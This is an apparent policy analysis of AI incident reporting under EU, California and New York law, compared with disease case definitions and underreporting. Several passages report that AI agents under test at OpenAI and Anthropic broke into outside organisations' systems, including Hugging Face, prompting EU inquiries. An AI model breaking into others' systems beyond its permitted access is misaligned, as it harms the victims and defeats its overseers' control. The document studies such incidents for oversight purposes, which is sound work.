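In the EU, the duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. But according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EU's governments gave final approval in June to an amendment that postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Uuk (2026), in *The EU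 AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the December 2027 date for one of these duties, assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights.

Whether the amendment also delays Article 73 depends on how one reads it. The Commission's original proposal postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets requirements for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it may have started to apply in August 2026 as planned. This probably makes no practical difference, because until the classification rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and providers have nothing to report under Article 73. The EU's 2, 10 and 15-day tiers therefore seem to have no practical effect until December 2027, apart from their use in the code of practice.

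The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November but, as far as public announcements show, has not issued a final version. Companies therefore have no settled official explanation of terms such as "indirectly leads to".

None of the authorities appears to have published any incident reports or counts. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and its first anonymized summary is due from 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. By contrast, the CDC publishes counts for notifiable diseases every week. At least one AI event has reached a regulator. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company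 that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026.

### How the lists can change

All three lists are in statutes, so adding a trigger generally takes a new law. Each law lets an agency make some changes, but mostly to who must report.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It can only recommend changes to the Legislature, and the required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's, but it has no express power to add an entry to the list of reportable incidents.

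The EU's arrangements have the same gap. The Commission can add high-risk uses or change the threshold for systemic risk through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. It must also consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses. But the four harms are in the body of the Act, so neither procedure can change them. The Commission can clarify what they mean in guidance, which it must reassess regularly, but it cannot use guidance to add a fifth harm.

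New York's arrangement is the most flexible, because the RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. PolicyRisk gives examples of what the office could add, including follow-up reports after an incident. The office's power to add a new kind of incident is less certain, because the statute defines what counts as one.

Legislatures can act quickly. New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, and by the end of March a new law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, had repealed and replaced it. The EU took about seven months from the Commission's proposal to final approval of its 2026 amendment. Both were faster than the almost three years governments needed to amend Annex 2 and the nine months or so an ordinary American disease listing takes.

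However, these are poor guides to how long a new trigger would take. The EU amendment gave companies more time, and New York's replacement brought a stricter bill closer to California's. A proposal to make companies report more would probably meet stronger opposition. No AI law has anything like Australia's emergency procedure for adding a disease. A yearly review of the incidents themselves would be a modest improvement, and California and the EU could add it to reviews they already have to carry out.

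### The Commission's inquiries

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission was investigating both companies under the EU's AI rules.

The AI Office had already begun making wider inquiries. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, reports that the first formal information requests were confirmed on 29 August and went to more than 30 recipients. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the two companies had both volunteered documents about the break-ins, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

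In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. A working register would already have given the Commission a count, at least of the incidents that met the register's definitions.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

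### Whether testing is exempt as research

Both companies could argue that the Act does not cover what happened, because the agents were being tested. Huxiu explains how three of the Act's definitions together support this argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company testing an unreleased model would then not yet be its provider, so its duty to report serious incidents would not have begun. Another article excludes research, testing and development before release in more general terms.

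The Act's text also supports the opposing argument. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, exempts purely internal use of a company's own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

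The Act's general exclusion for testing has an exception for tests in "real world conditions", which it defines as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even though an agent that reaches the live internet is plainly in the real world. The exception is therefore probably not the Commission's best argument.

The duty to report may depend largely on whether the model was already on the market. If a released model breaks out of an internal test, the company is already its provider and can hardly call the test pre-release research. If the model is new, the company has a much stronger claim to the research exemption. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This would be a serious gap, since companies usually test their most capable models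 before releasing them.

For the most part, SB 53 applies even before a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, the definition of catastrophic risk covers development and storage, and the report form has a question about internal use. Similarly, a laboratory worker who catches SARS from a sample is a notifiable case, because Annex 2 applies whatever the source of the disease. An AI register should state explicitly that it covers tests and unreleased models.

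### Other jurisdictions

Elsewhere, binding duties on model developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models. It records provisions in four areas, including serious-incident reporting, and treats a confirmed absence as a finding. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas and eleven had them in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each area.

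Reporting duties in these places mostly run through channels that governments built for other purposes. They fall on businesses that use AI or supply it to the public, and seldom on the company that trained the model. A bank might have to tell its financial supervisor about a faulty AI system, while the model's developer had no duty to tell anyone. If the same model failed in a bank, a hospital and a school, three agencies could each receive one report and none would see the pattern. Disease reporting avoids this because every doctor who sees measles reports it to the health department, however the patient caught it.

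The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reaches a similar result from public information on 24 countries. It rates fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, as having relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the rating combines the two, a country that required incident reports but ignored near misses might have scored badly.

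## Deciding what counts as a case, for diseases and for AI

The AI laws leave companies to interpret phrases such as "indirectly leads to". Health agencies leave less to interpretation by publishing a case definition for each disease on their lists. AI incidents have only general definitions so far. An obvious objection to more exact ones is that a laboratory can test for a virus but not for most of the harm that AI causes.

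### How a disease definition works

Most case definitions combine up to three kinds of evidence. Clinical criteria cover symptoms and signs, such as fever or pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Laboratory criteria cover tests for the pathogen or for antibodies to it, and exposure criteria cover the patient's travel and contacts. The combination of evidence determines how a case is graded. Typically, a suspected case has matching symptoms and sometimes a possible exposure, a probable case has stronger evidence of the same kinds, and a confirmed case has a positive test.

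American state epidemiologists add a technical supplement to each definition, which translates the wording into logic that a computer can apply (CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020) requires one). The supplement contains tables in which each column is one way of qualifying as a case. CSTE's *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation* explains the letters in the columns:

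- **S (sufficient):** this criterion is enough without any other.
- **N (necessary):** the case must meet every N in the column.
- **O (one or more):** the case must meet at least one O from each category in the column, such as clinical or laboratory.

The table below puts the main criteria from CDC's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome associated coronavirus disease* (2003) into this notation. The layout is illustrative, not CSTE's own.

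| Category | Criterion | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Early illness: at least two symptoms from a list that includes fever, chills, headache and diarrhoea | | O |
| Clinical | Mild-to-moderate illness: fever above 38°C, with a cough or difficulty breathing | | O |
| Clinical | Severe illness: the same, with pneumonia or acute respiratory distress | N | O |
| Laboratory | Antibodies to the SARS virus | | O |
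| Laboratory | Virus grown from a patient's sample | | O |
| Laboratory | Genetic material from the virus, confirmed by a reference laboratory | | O |
| Exposure | Close contact with a confirmed case | O | |
| Exposure | Close contact with an ill person whom officials can link to a confirmed case | O | |

A probable case therefore requires severe illness and one of the two exposures. A confirmed case requires illness of any severity and one of the positive tests. No criterion is marked S, because even a positive test counts only if the patient has a matching illness. Officials can exclude a case, for example if another diagnosis fully explains the illness.

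The same revision, CDC's *Revised U.S. Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003), introduced the "report under investigation", a broad class for patients with suspicious symptoms or exposures. Local officials would monitor these patients so that they could act quickly if a test came back positive, but only cases that met the narrower definition would enter the weekly national statistics. An AI authority could do the same by responding to allegations at once but publishing counts only of incidents it had verified.

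Countries draw the line for reporting in different places. American states tell CDC about a SARS case before anyone has classified it, whereas Australian states notify only confirmed cases, under a case definition that dates from 2004. According to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2022), a definition for probable cases is "currently in preparation".

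### SARS before there was a test

When SARS spread beyond China in early 2003, nobody knew what caused it, so WHO's first case definition relied on symptoms and exposure alone. The Hong Kong SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology* reproduces it. A suspected case needed a fever above 38°C, a respiratory symptom such as a cough, and either close contact with a SARS patient or recent travel to an affected area. Pneumonia on a chest X-ray made a suspected case probable.

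Fever and cough are common, so officials identified SARS cases mainly by exposure, and they had to keep revising the exposure criteria as the disease spread. *Risk Factors for SARS among Persons without Known Contact with SARS Patients* describes the changes in Beijing, where the case definition never included laboratory testing. At first a patient had to have had close contact with a known case or have infected somebody else. From 4 April officials also accepted contact with a healthcare facility or an affected area, and after 3 May living in Beijing was enough to meet the exposure criteria.

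CDC added laboratory criteria on 29 April, after scientists had identified the virus. This made it possible to check how well the earlier criteria had worked. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* (Schrag, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) reports the results. Health departments sent CDC 1,460 reports of unexplained respiratory illness. Of these patients, 398 met the criteria for symptoms and exposure, including 72 who had pneumonia and so counted as probable cases. Blood tests confirmed SARS in eight of the 398 and ruled it out in 206. The other 184 cases were never resolved because nobody had collected the second blood sample, which has to be taken weeks after the illness begins.

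Only 4% of the patients with a definite result had SARS. Among the probable cases, the figure was 17%. Nearly half of those tested for other infections had one, often a common cold virus or influenza. But all eight confirmed patients had already been classed as probable cases. The number of infected people the definition missed is unknown because CDC tested only people who met it.

Similar criteria did much better in Hong Kong, probably because SARS was far more common there. *Diagnostic Criteria during SARS Outbreak in Hong Kong* (Chan, Lee and colleagues, 2004) cites an estimate that 54% of the patients who met the criteria at one hospital's screening clinic had SARS. The same would be true of a definition for AI incidents. A complaint that an AI agent deleted files is more likely to be correct at a company that lets agents delete files, so a definition that works for one product could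 produce mostly false alarms for another.

### How a new definition changes the count

The American SARS count halved in two days in July 2003 because CDC started excluding people who had no antibodies to the virus more than 21 days after falling ill. CDC's *Update to SARS Case Definition Reduces US Cases by Half* (2003) gives 418 cases on 15 July and 211 on 17 July. The usual worldwide figure of about 8,100 cases uses a different definition, which counts probable cases. It includes 29 Americans, although only eight had laboratory evidence of infection.

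China's change to its COVID-19 criteria in February 2020 had the opposite effect. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, had counted only patients with a positive test. On 12 February it began to also count patients with symptoms and signs of pneumonia on a scan. The Straits Times' *Sudden surge* (2020) gives 1,638 new cases in Hubei for 11 February and 14,840 for the next day. Of these 14,840, 13,332 were clinical diagnoses, so Hubei would have had 1,508 new cases under the old definition, slightly fewer than the day before.

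The official reason for the change, according to China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, was to give these patients standard treatment sooner. That is a good reason to treat somebody as a COVID-19 patient, but the change made the daily count much harder to interpret. The CDC tries to prevent this by telling doctors not to use its case definitions for diagnosis.

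For consistency, WHO left the clinically diagnosed patients out of its daily report of 13 February (WHO (2020)), and it asked China when in the outbreak they had fallen ill and whether some had previously been counted as suspected cases. The next day's report (WHO (2020)) listed the two groups in separate columns, with 36,602 laboratory-confirmed cases and 15,384 clinically diagnosed ones in Hubei. An AI authority that revised a definition could publish the old and new counts side by side for a year or two.

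The February change was one of several. Tsang, Wu and colleagues found seven versions of the Chinese definition between 15 January and 3 March (*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, 2020). The first was very narrow, requiring a link to Wuhan, several signs of viral pneumonia, a failed course of antibiotics, and a full genetic sequence of the virus. Later versions dropped the antibiotic requirement, accepted a quicker genetic test and allowed links to other places.

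Tsang and colleagues estimated that three of China's revisions to its COVID-19 case definition raised the share of infections counted as cases by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2, or more than eightyfold in all. If the fifth version had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have had about 232,000 confirmed cases by 20 February (range 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508. These estimates come from a model that assumes exponential growth. But the broader definitions clearly raised the count, so anyone who ignored the revisions would have overestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. A rising count of AI incidents could mislead people in the same way if editors or regulators had broadened the definition during the period counted.

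An agreed international definition does not guarantee comparable counts. WHO allowed countries to depart from its COVID-19 case definition, and *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries it covered did so. More than a third of these countries had no category for probable cases, and about a third accepted something other than a laboratory test as confirmation.

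### Three definitions of an AI incident

Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is the closest thing to an international standard. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harms are similar to the four in the EU's AI Act, but they also include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

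*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". The Georgetown centre CSET, which has proposed standard contents for mandatory incident reports, uses a third definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, this definition starts from the OECD's but also counts near misses as incidents.

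| | Do near misses count? | How much must AI have contributed? | Whose allegation is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No, they are "hazards" | It led to the harm, directly or indirectly | The definition does not specify. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Without it, the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way | Anyone's, if a public source supports the main facts |
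| CSET proposal | Yes | Apparently as for the OECD | That of whoever must report. Volunteers and the public can also report, and an independent agency investigates |

The database's rule on near misses is narrow. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By this rule, an AI agent's attempt to delete a company's code would not count if the agent's own permission check stopped it. Many safety engineers would still want to know about the attempt, since the check might fail next time.

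The OECD's word "indirectly" sets no lower limit on how much an AI system must contribute to a harm. The database uses a *but-for test*. A particular harm fails this test if it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned. A scam that uses a cloned voice passes even if the cloning software worked perfectly. A leak of employees' data from a company's AI project fails if the cause was an ordinary mistake in access controls.

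The test is easy to state, but it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the questions that CSET's annotators answer when they classify some of the database's incidents by type of harm. One question is whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome, and annotators can answer yes, no or, if they don't know, maybe.

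AI and disease definitions differ most in whose claim is enough to establish a case. The database's editors record public allegations without trying to settle whether they are true. They express doubt in an entry's title with words such as "reportedly", which they remove once a court or regulator has made a finding. Most entries would count as suspected cases on a disease list. The editors could formally grade the certainty of each entry, because they already know which ones rest on a lawsuit, a company's admission or an official finding. The OECD and CSET definitions have no grades of certainty either, though CSET's investigative agency could supply the evidence for them.

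### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine learning system. Nobody had used the trick to cause harm, so it wasn't an incident. The editors created a separate category, the *issue*, for harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has detected. In 2024 they planned to align this category with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

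McGregor and colleagues also introduced the *variant*, a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. If a translation program insults one user and then insults another in the same way, the second event is a variant of the first. They expected generative AI to produce incidents too quickly for editors to write up each one, and hoped that large sets of variants would help developers test their systems.

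A variant is much like a further case in an outbreak with a known source. But the editors can identify a variant only if they know which system was involved. If they don't, the guide advises them to mark the events only as related. News reports often leave out the model's name, so this could easily happen.

### What counts as one incident

Health officials can usually count patients, but AI incidents have no such obvious unit. Sidhu and colleagues list the questions this raises among the field's open problems.

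It can be hard to tell when an incident began or ended. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear when the faulty components came into use. The end is also unclear, since many children went into foster care because of the accusations. By convention, the database's editors date the start of an incident to the harmful event if they can, then to the first known harm, and, as a last resort, to the news report. This is good enough for sorting incidents by year, but it doesn't measure how long they lasted.

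It can also be unclear whether repeated failures count as one incident or several. One entry in the database covers a single pile-up in a tunnel, allegedly caused by a Tesla braking suddenly, while another covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such accidents apart.

Editors may also create one entry for an influence campaign and another for a notable part of it, such as a single fake video. This helps people find the video, but anyone who adds up the entries will count the video twice.

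Incidents are hardest to count when many products use the same model. Suppose an update to a language model makes it give dangerous advice about drug doses, and twenty companies have built the model into their health apps. An authority could count one incident (the update), twenty (the apps) or one for every patient harmed. Health agencies count each patient as a case and link the cases that share a source. An AI register could do the same if every report gave the model's name and version, which would serve the same purpose as a virus's subtype.

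The link would sometimes be wrong, because companies adapt the models they buy, and two apps built on the same model may not fail in the same way. Counting victims also doesn't work if nobody can identify them. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm.

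Even a consistent count doesn't show whether a product is becoming more dangerous, because the count also depends on how many people use the product. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. If a chatbot's users double while harmful conversations rise by half, the harm per user falls by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating". They advise against giving an estimate if its plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

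### How far annotators agree

Few studies measure whether different people classify the same AI incident alike. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports a test in which three of its authors independently tagged five AI security incidents. Their agreement, measured as the number of tags the coders shared divided by the number that any of them used, averaged 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When ChatGPT did the tagging, its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Five incidents is a tiny sample, and people who designed the categories should agree more than outsiders would.

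Engineers with internal records did better at classifying incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 failures in an AI service by root cause, such as an infrastructure fault or a badly configured model. Two raters first tried the sorting rules on about a fifth of the incidents and rewrote the rules where they had disagreed. When the researchers later relabelled 31 incidents as a check, about 90% of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89 out of 1.

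Better records and a simpler task probably explain much of the gap. The engineers chose among four causes, while the coders of security incidents could apply any number of tags. Both studies began with events that somebody had already accepted as incidents, so neither measured agreement on whether an event was an incident at all, which is what the designers of a register would most need to know. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found three entries in its sample that might not qualify, depending on the definition, and recommended regular audits of the databases.

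CSET has two people annotate each incident independently and then reviews their work. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreements among annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. Disease officials also have trouble applying broad criteria. When national focal points judged hypothetical events for WHO, they were little better than chance at identifying the ones that did not need reporting. An AI authority should therefore pilot each definition on real reports, as the engineers did, before making it binding.

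### Whether AI incidents can have a test

A laboratory can identify a virus from a sample without relying on the doctor who reported the case, and a second laboratory can check the result. Most AI harms leave no such sample. Paeth and colleagues argue that some facts about an incident may be unattainable even if the law requires companies to report. Logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. If so, a disease-style definition might make the count look more precise than it is.

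Health agencies have counted cases without a test, though. The United States counted SARS cases by symptoms and exposure for six weeks, and Beijing did so throughout its outbreak. These definitions were good enough for deciding whom to isolate and whose contacts to trace.

Case definitions often misclassify people. Hsu, Champaloux and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Suspected Case Definition*, checked the definition of a suspected Ebola case against laboratory results from Guinea. The definition identified 68.9% of the people who had Ebola and correctly ruled out 49.6% of those who did not. *Accuracy of yellow fever case definition of epidemiologic surveillance, São Paulo, 2018* reports that WHO's definition identified 53.8% of cases at one hospital and Brazil's identified 59.0%.

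These error rates are known only because both diseases have a laboratory test. For an AI harm without such a test, an authority could be wrong just as often and never find out. The yellow fever study used the test results to write a new definition of a suspected case, which identified 88.3%. As a partial remedy, an AI authority could similarly investigate a sample of incidents in depth and use the findings to improve its criteria for the rest.

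Laboratory tests are also less conclusive than the objection implies. Early genetic tests for SARS missed 30% to 40% of infections. A positive test showed that the patient had the virus, but not that the virus had caused the illness. One of the eight confirmed American patients also had signs of influenza B. Officials still counted that patient because the definition required only a matching illness and a positive test, not proof of what would have happened without the virus.

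An AI definition could avoid the but-for question in the same way. For example, an entry could cover any crash that injured someone while an automated driving system was in control, regardless of who was at fault. The entry would include some crashes that the system did not cause, but different officials would count the same crashes.

For entries like this, system logs can provide much of the evidence that a laboratory test provides for a disease, such as a record of the commands an agent ran or the words a chatbot produced. But logs don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

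The logs, unlike a blood sample, usually belong to the company under suspicion. An authority would need the power to demand copies and a rule requiring companies to keep logs for a minimum time. Otherwise many incidents could be neither confirmed nor ruled out, like the 184 American SARS cases that lacked a second blood sample. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer may have no logs.

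The table below sorts some common kinds of incident by how much the records could settle.

| Kind of incident | What could confirm the facts | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers | The developer's logs and, independently, the victim's | Whether its instructions allowed it |
| Theft of a model's weights | Access logs, or a copy found elsewhere | Often only who did it |
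| A crash under automated driving | The vehicle's records | Whether a human would have avoided it |
| False citations in a court filing | The filing, checked against published cases | Whether AI wrote them, if the lawyer denies it |
| Self-harm after conversations with a chatbot | The transcript and medical records | Whether the conversations contributed |
| A damaging fake video | The video, and sometimes the generator's logs | Whether AI made it, if no logs exist, and how much harm it did |
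| Discrimination in hiring | Statistics on many decisions | Whether the AI disadvantaged a particular applicant |
| Political polarisation through recommendations | Records of what users saw | Whether harm occurred, to whom and how much |

The first four types of incident could have definitions nearly as firm as those for diseases with a laboratory test. Break-ins are especially suitable, because the victim's logs provide a check that the AI company does not control. False citations are nearly as suitable, since anyone can look up whether a cited court case exists.

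Self-harm and fake videos are more like SARS in March 2003. An authority could define suspected and probable cases but often couldn't confirm them. For self-harm, it could count people who harmed themselves after a chatbot had encouraged them to, without claiming that the chatbot was the cause. This would be less informative than a count of deaths caused by chatbots, but much easier to repeat from year to year.

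Discrimination can be confirmed for a group even if no single decision proves it, so the reportable unit should be the AI system rather than the individual applicant. Polarisation is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event to report, so better logs would not turn it into a series of cases.

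## What disease lists miss, and how health agencies look beyond them

Health agencies miss cases for three reasons: the disease isn't on the list, a doctor doesn't diagnose or report it even though the case definition is clear, or officials know about it and conceal it. A longer list would help only with the first problem. Finding undiagnosed or unreported cases takes more testing and simpler reporting, and exposing concealment takes sources that the government doesn't control.

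### Diseases that are not on the list

In the late 1990s a WHO team followed up rumours of outbreaks. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes 246 outbreaks between July 1997 and July 1999 that the team considered internationally important. At the time, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to WHO. Cholera accounted for 78 of the outbreaks, and plague and yellow fever for at most 24 each, since no category other than cholera exceeded 24. At least 120 outbreaks, about half, therefore involved diseases that were not notifiable.

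HIV was probably the most serious omission. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and the virus spread around the world, but it was never on the international list. Listing it might not have helped much, though. People usually carry HIV for years before they fall ill, and no blood test was available until 1985, so early reports of AIDS would have reflected infections from long before. Fidler was also unsure what the 2005 rules would contribute against HIV.

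National governments also leave diseases out on purpose, most often common infections that officials could not follow up one by one. Doctors in the West Bank, for example, don't have to report shingles or bacterial pneumonia, though *Barriers to disease notification among primary healthcare physicians in West Bank, Palestine* (Tuffaha, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 64 of 223 doctors answered correctly about shingles. For ordinary influenza, weekly figures from a sample of clinics can show when the season starts and whether it is worse than the last one. Requiring doctors to report every case would create far more work and still miss most patients, who never take a test.

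How a disease spreads can also affect what a list omits. In China, tuberculosis is notifiable if it affects the lungs but not if it affects only other parts of the body, according to *Incomplete tuberculosis reporting and registration to the surveillance system in southwestern China*. Patients with the unlisted form seldom infect anyone, which probably explains the choice, but leaving them out means the official count understates how many people have tuberculosis.

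Diabetes and heart disease are missing from most lists because they develop over years and don't pass from person to person, so a quick report would prevent no further cases. Governments estimate how common they are from household surveys, hospital records and death certificates. The non-infectious entries on the American list, such as lead in the blood, are different because a report can help officials find and remove a source of exposure.

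### Cases that nobody diagnoses or reports

CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of an epidemiology training course, uses American data from 1975 to follow 100 people infected with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Of these, 76 had symptoms and 28 saw a doctor. Laboratories tested samples from nine and found the bacterium in seven. The local health department heard about six of them, on average 11 days after they fell ill, and CDC heard 18 days after that.

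Of the 94 people missing from the count, 93 never had a positive test, and one had a positive test that nobody reported. Full compliance with the reporting law would therefore have raised the count only from six to seven. The researchers who collected the data advised multiplying reported *Shigella* cases by 20 to estimate the true number.

Most studies of reporting completeness leave out people who were never diagnosed, which makes reporting look much more complete than it would if they were counted. The figures below are hard to compare because each has a different denominator.

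| Disease and place | Compared with | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Shigella*, United States, 1975 | All estimated infections | 6% |
| Hepatitis A, eight studies in countries where it is not endemic | Diagnosed cases | 4% to 97%, pooled estimate 59% |
| Measles, West Bank, 2024–2025 | Each doctor's latest suspected case, by the doctor's own account | 81% |
| Rare, serious diseases such as rabies and botulism, United States | Diagnosed cases | Sometimes close to 100% |

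The hepatitis A figures come from *Underreporting of hepatitis A in non-endemic countries*, which attributes part of their wide range to how reporting was organised. Reporting was more complete where computers sent reports automatically or where particular staff were clearly responsible for sending them.

Researchers often estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two sources. Suppose doctors report 80 tuberculosis patients, laboratories have records of 60, and 40 people are on both lists. The doctors reported two-thirds of the laboratories' patients. If they also reported two-thirds of all patients, the true total is 120, and 20 people are on neither list. This method, called *capture–recapture*, assumes that the two lists are independent. If both tend to miss the same people, such as those who can't afford a doctor, the estimate will be too low.

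*Inventory study on completeness of tuberculosis case notifications in Poland in 2018* (Domaszewska, Korzeniewska-Kosela and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to real data. Poland's register had 4,075 tuberculosis cases in which a laboratory had grown the bacterium. The study matched only 3,789 of them to laboratory records, although every such result must have come from a laboratory. Either some laboratory records were missing or the matching failed, so the laboratory records were an imperfect check on the register.

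*Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* (Meadows, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2022), the broadest recent review, collected estimates from 42 studies of how completely cases are reported and looked for what predicted them. The strongest predictor was how deadly the disease is. Each extra percentage point in the death rate raised the odds that a case entered the official count by about 7%. At that rate, the odds of a case being counted are roughly eight times as high for a disease that kills 30% of patients as for one that kills almost nobody.

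Sexually transmitted infections had about 12 times the odds of being reported as other diseases with the same death rate, perhaps because many countries screen for them and trace contacts. This suggests that the completeness of reporting depends heavily on whether anyone looks for cases. But more than half of the estimates came from the countries best prepared for epidemics, so the results are less reliable for poor countries.

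### Why doctors don't report

CDC says doctors' reasons for not reporting cases include not knowing which diseases are notifiable, assuming that the laboratory will report, disliking the paperwork, worrying about patients' privacy, and believing that the health department does nothing with the reports. In *Notifiable condition reporting practices*, 55% of the health care providers surveyed said they were often unsure who was responsible for reporting, and 52% were unsure how health agencies used the reports.

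Tuffaha and colleagues' survey of West Bank doctors suggests that a positive attitude to reporting isn't enough. Although 93% had one, 61% lacked the time to report and 38% were unsure which diseases to report. Also, 61% wrongly believed that they needed a laboratory result first. This mistake matters most for measles, which doctors there must report as soon as they suspect it. Of the 78 doctors who had seen a suspected case in the past year, 63 said they had reported the latest one, but only 33 of them immediately.

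Doctors who had recently received feedback from a supervisor had about four times the odds of reporting chickenpox, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 11 times. Doctors' scores for knowledge and attitude did not clearly predict whether they reported, but the scores were crude, so this is weak evidence against training. The feedback result suggests that someone should respond to the people who send reports.

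Health departments can also offer doctors something they need. CDC gives the example of botulism antitoxin, which a doctor may be able to get only through the health department, so a doctor with a botulism patient will call the department whether or not the law requires it. Few AI companies would need anything from a regulator that badly, but early warning of attacks on other companies might be nearly as valuable.

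Underreporting is more misleading when some kinds of cases are more likely to be reported than others. Doctors are more likely to report severe illness, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is, and diseases that are in the news. Both biases affected the American figures for toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous illness linked to tampons, in the early 1980s. Early reports greatly overstated the death rate, and after the publicity faded, reports fell faster than cases.

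### The cost of honest reporting

Officials sometimes know about an outbreak and say nothing, as Chinese officials did with SARS. Meadows and colleagues found that reporting was less complete in countries whose media favour the government. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, concludes that governments report late when they are unwilling to report as well as when they are unable to.

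The problem also exists below the national level. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 people trained in investigating outbreaks and interviewed 16 of them. Half of those surveyed rated staff shortages as a high-impact barrier, more than for any other barrier. The study also found that fear of economic loss and damaged reputations discouraged reporting. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so it can't show how often this happens.

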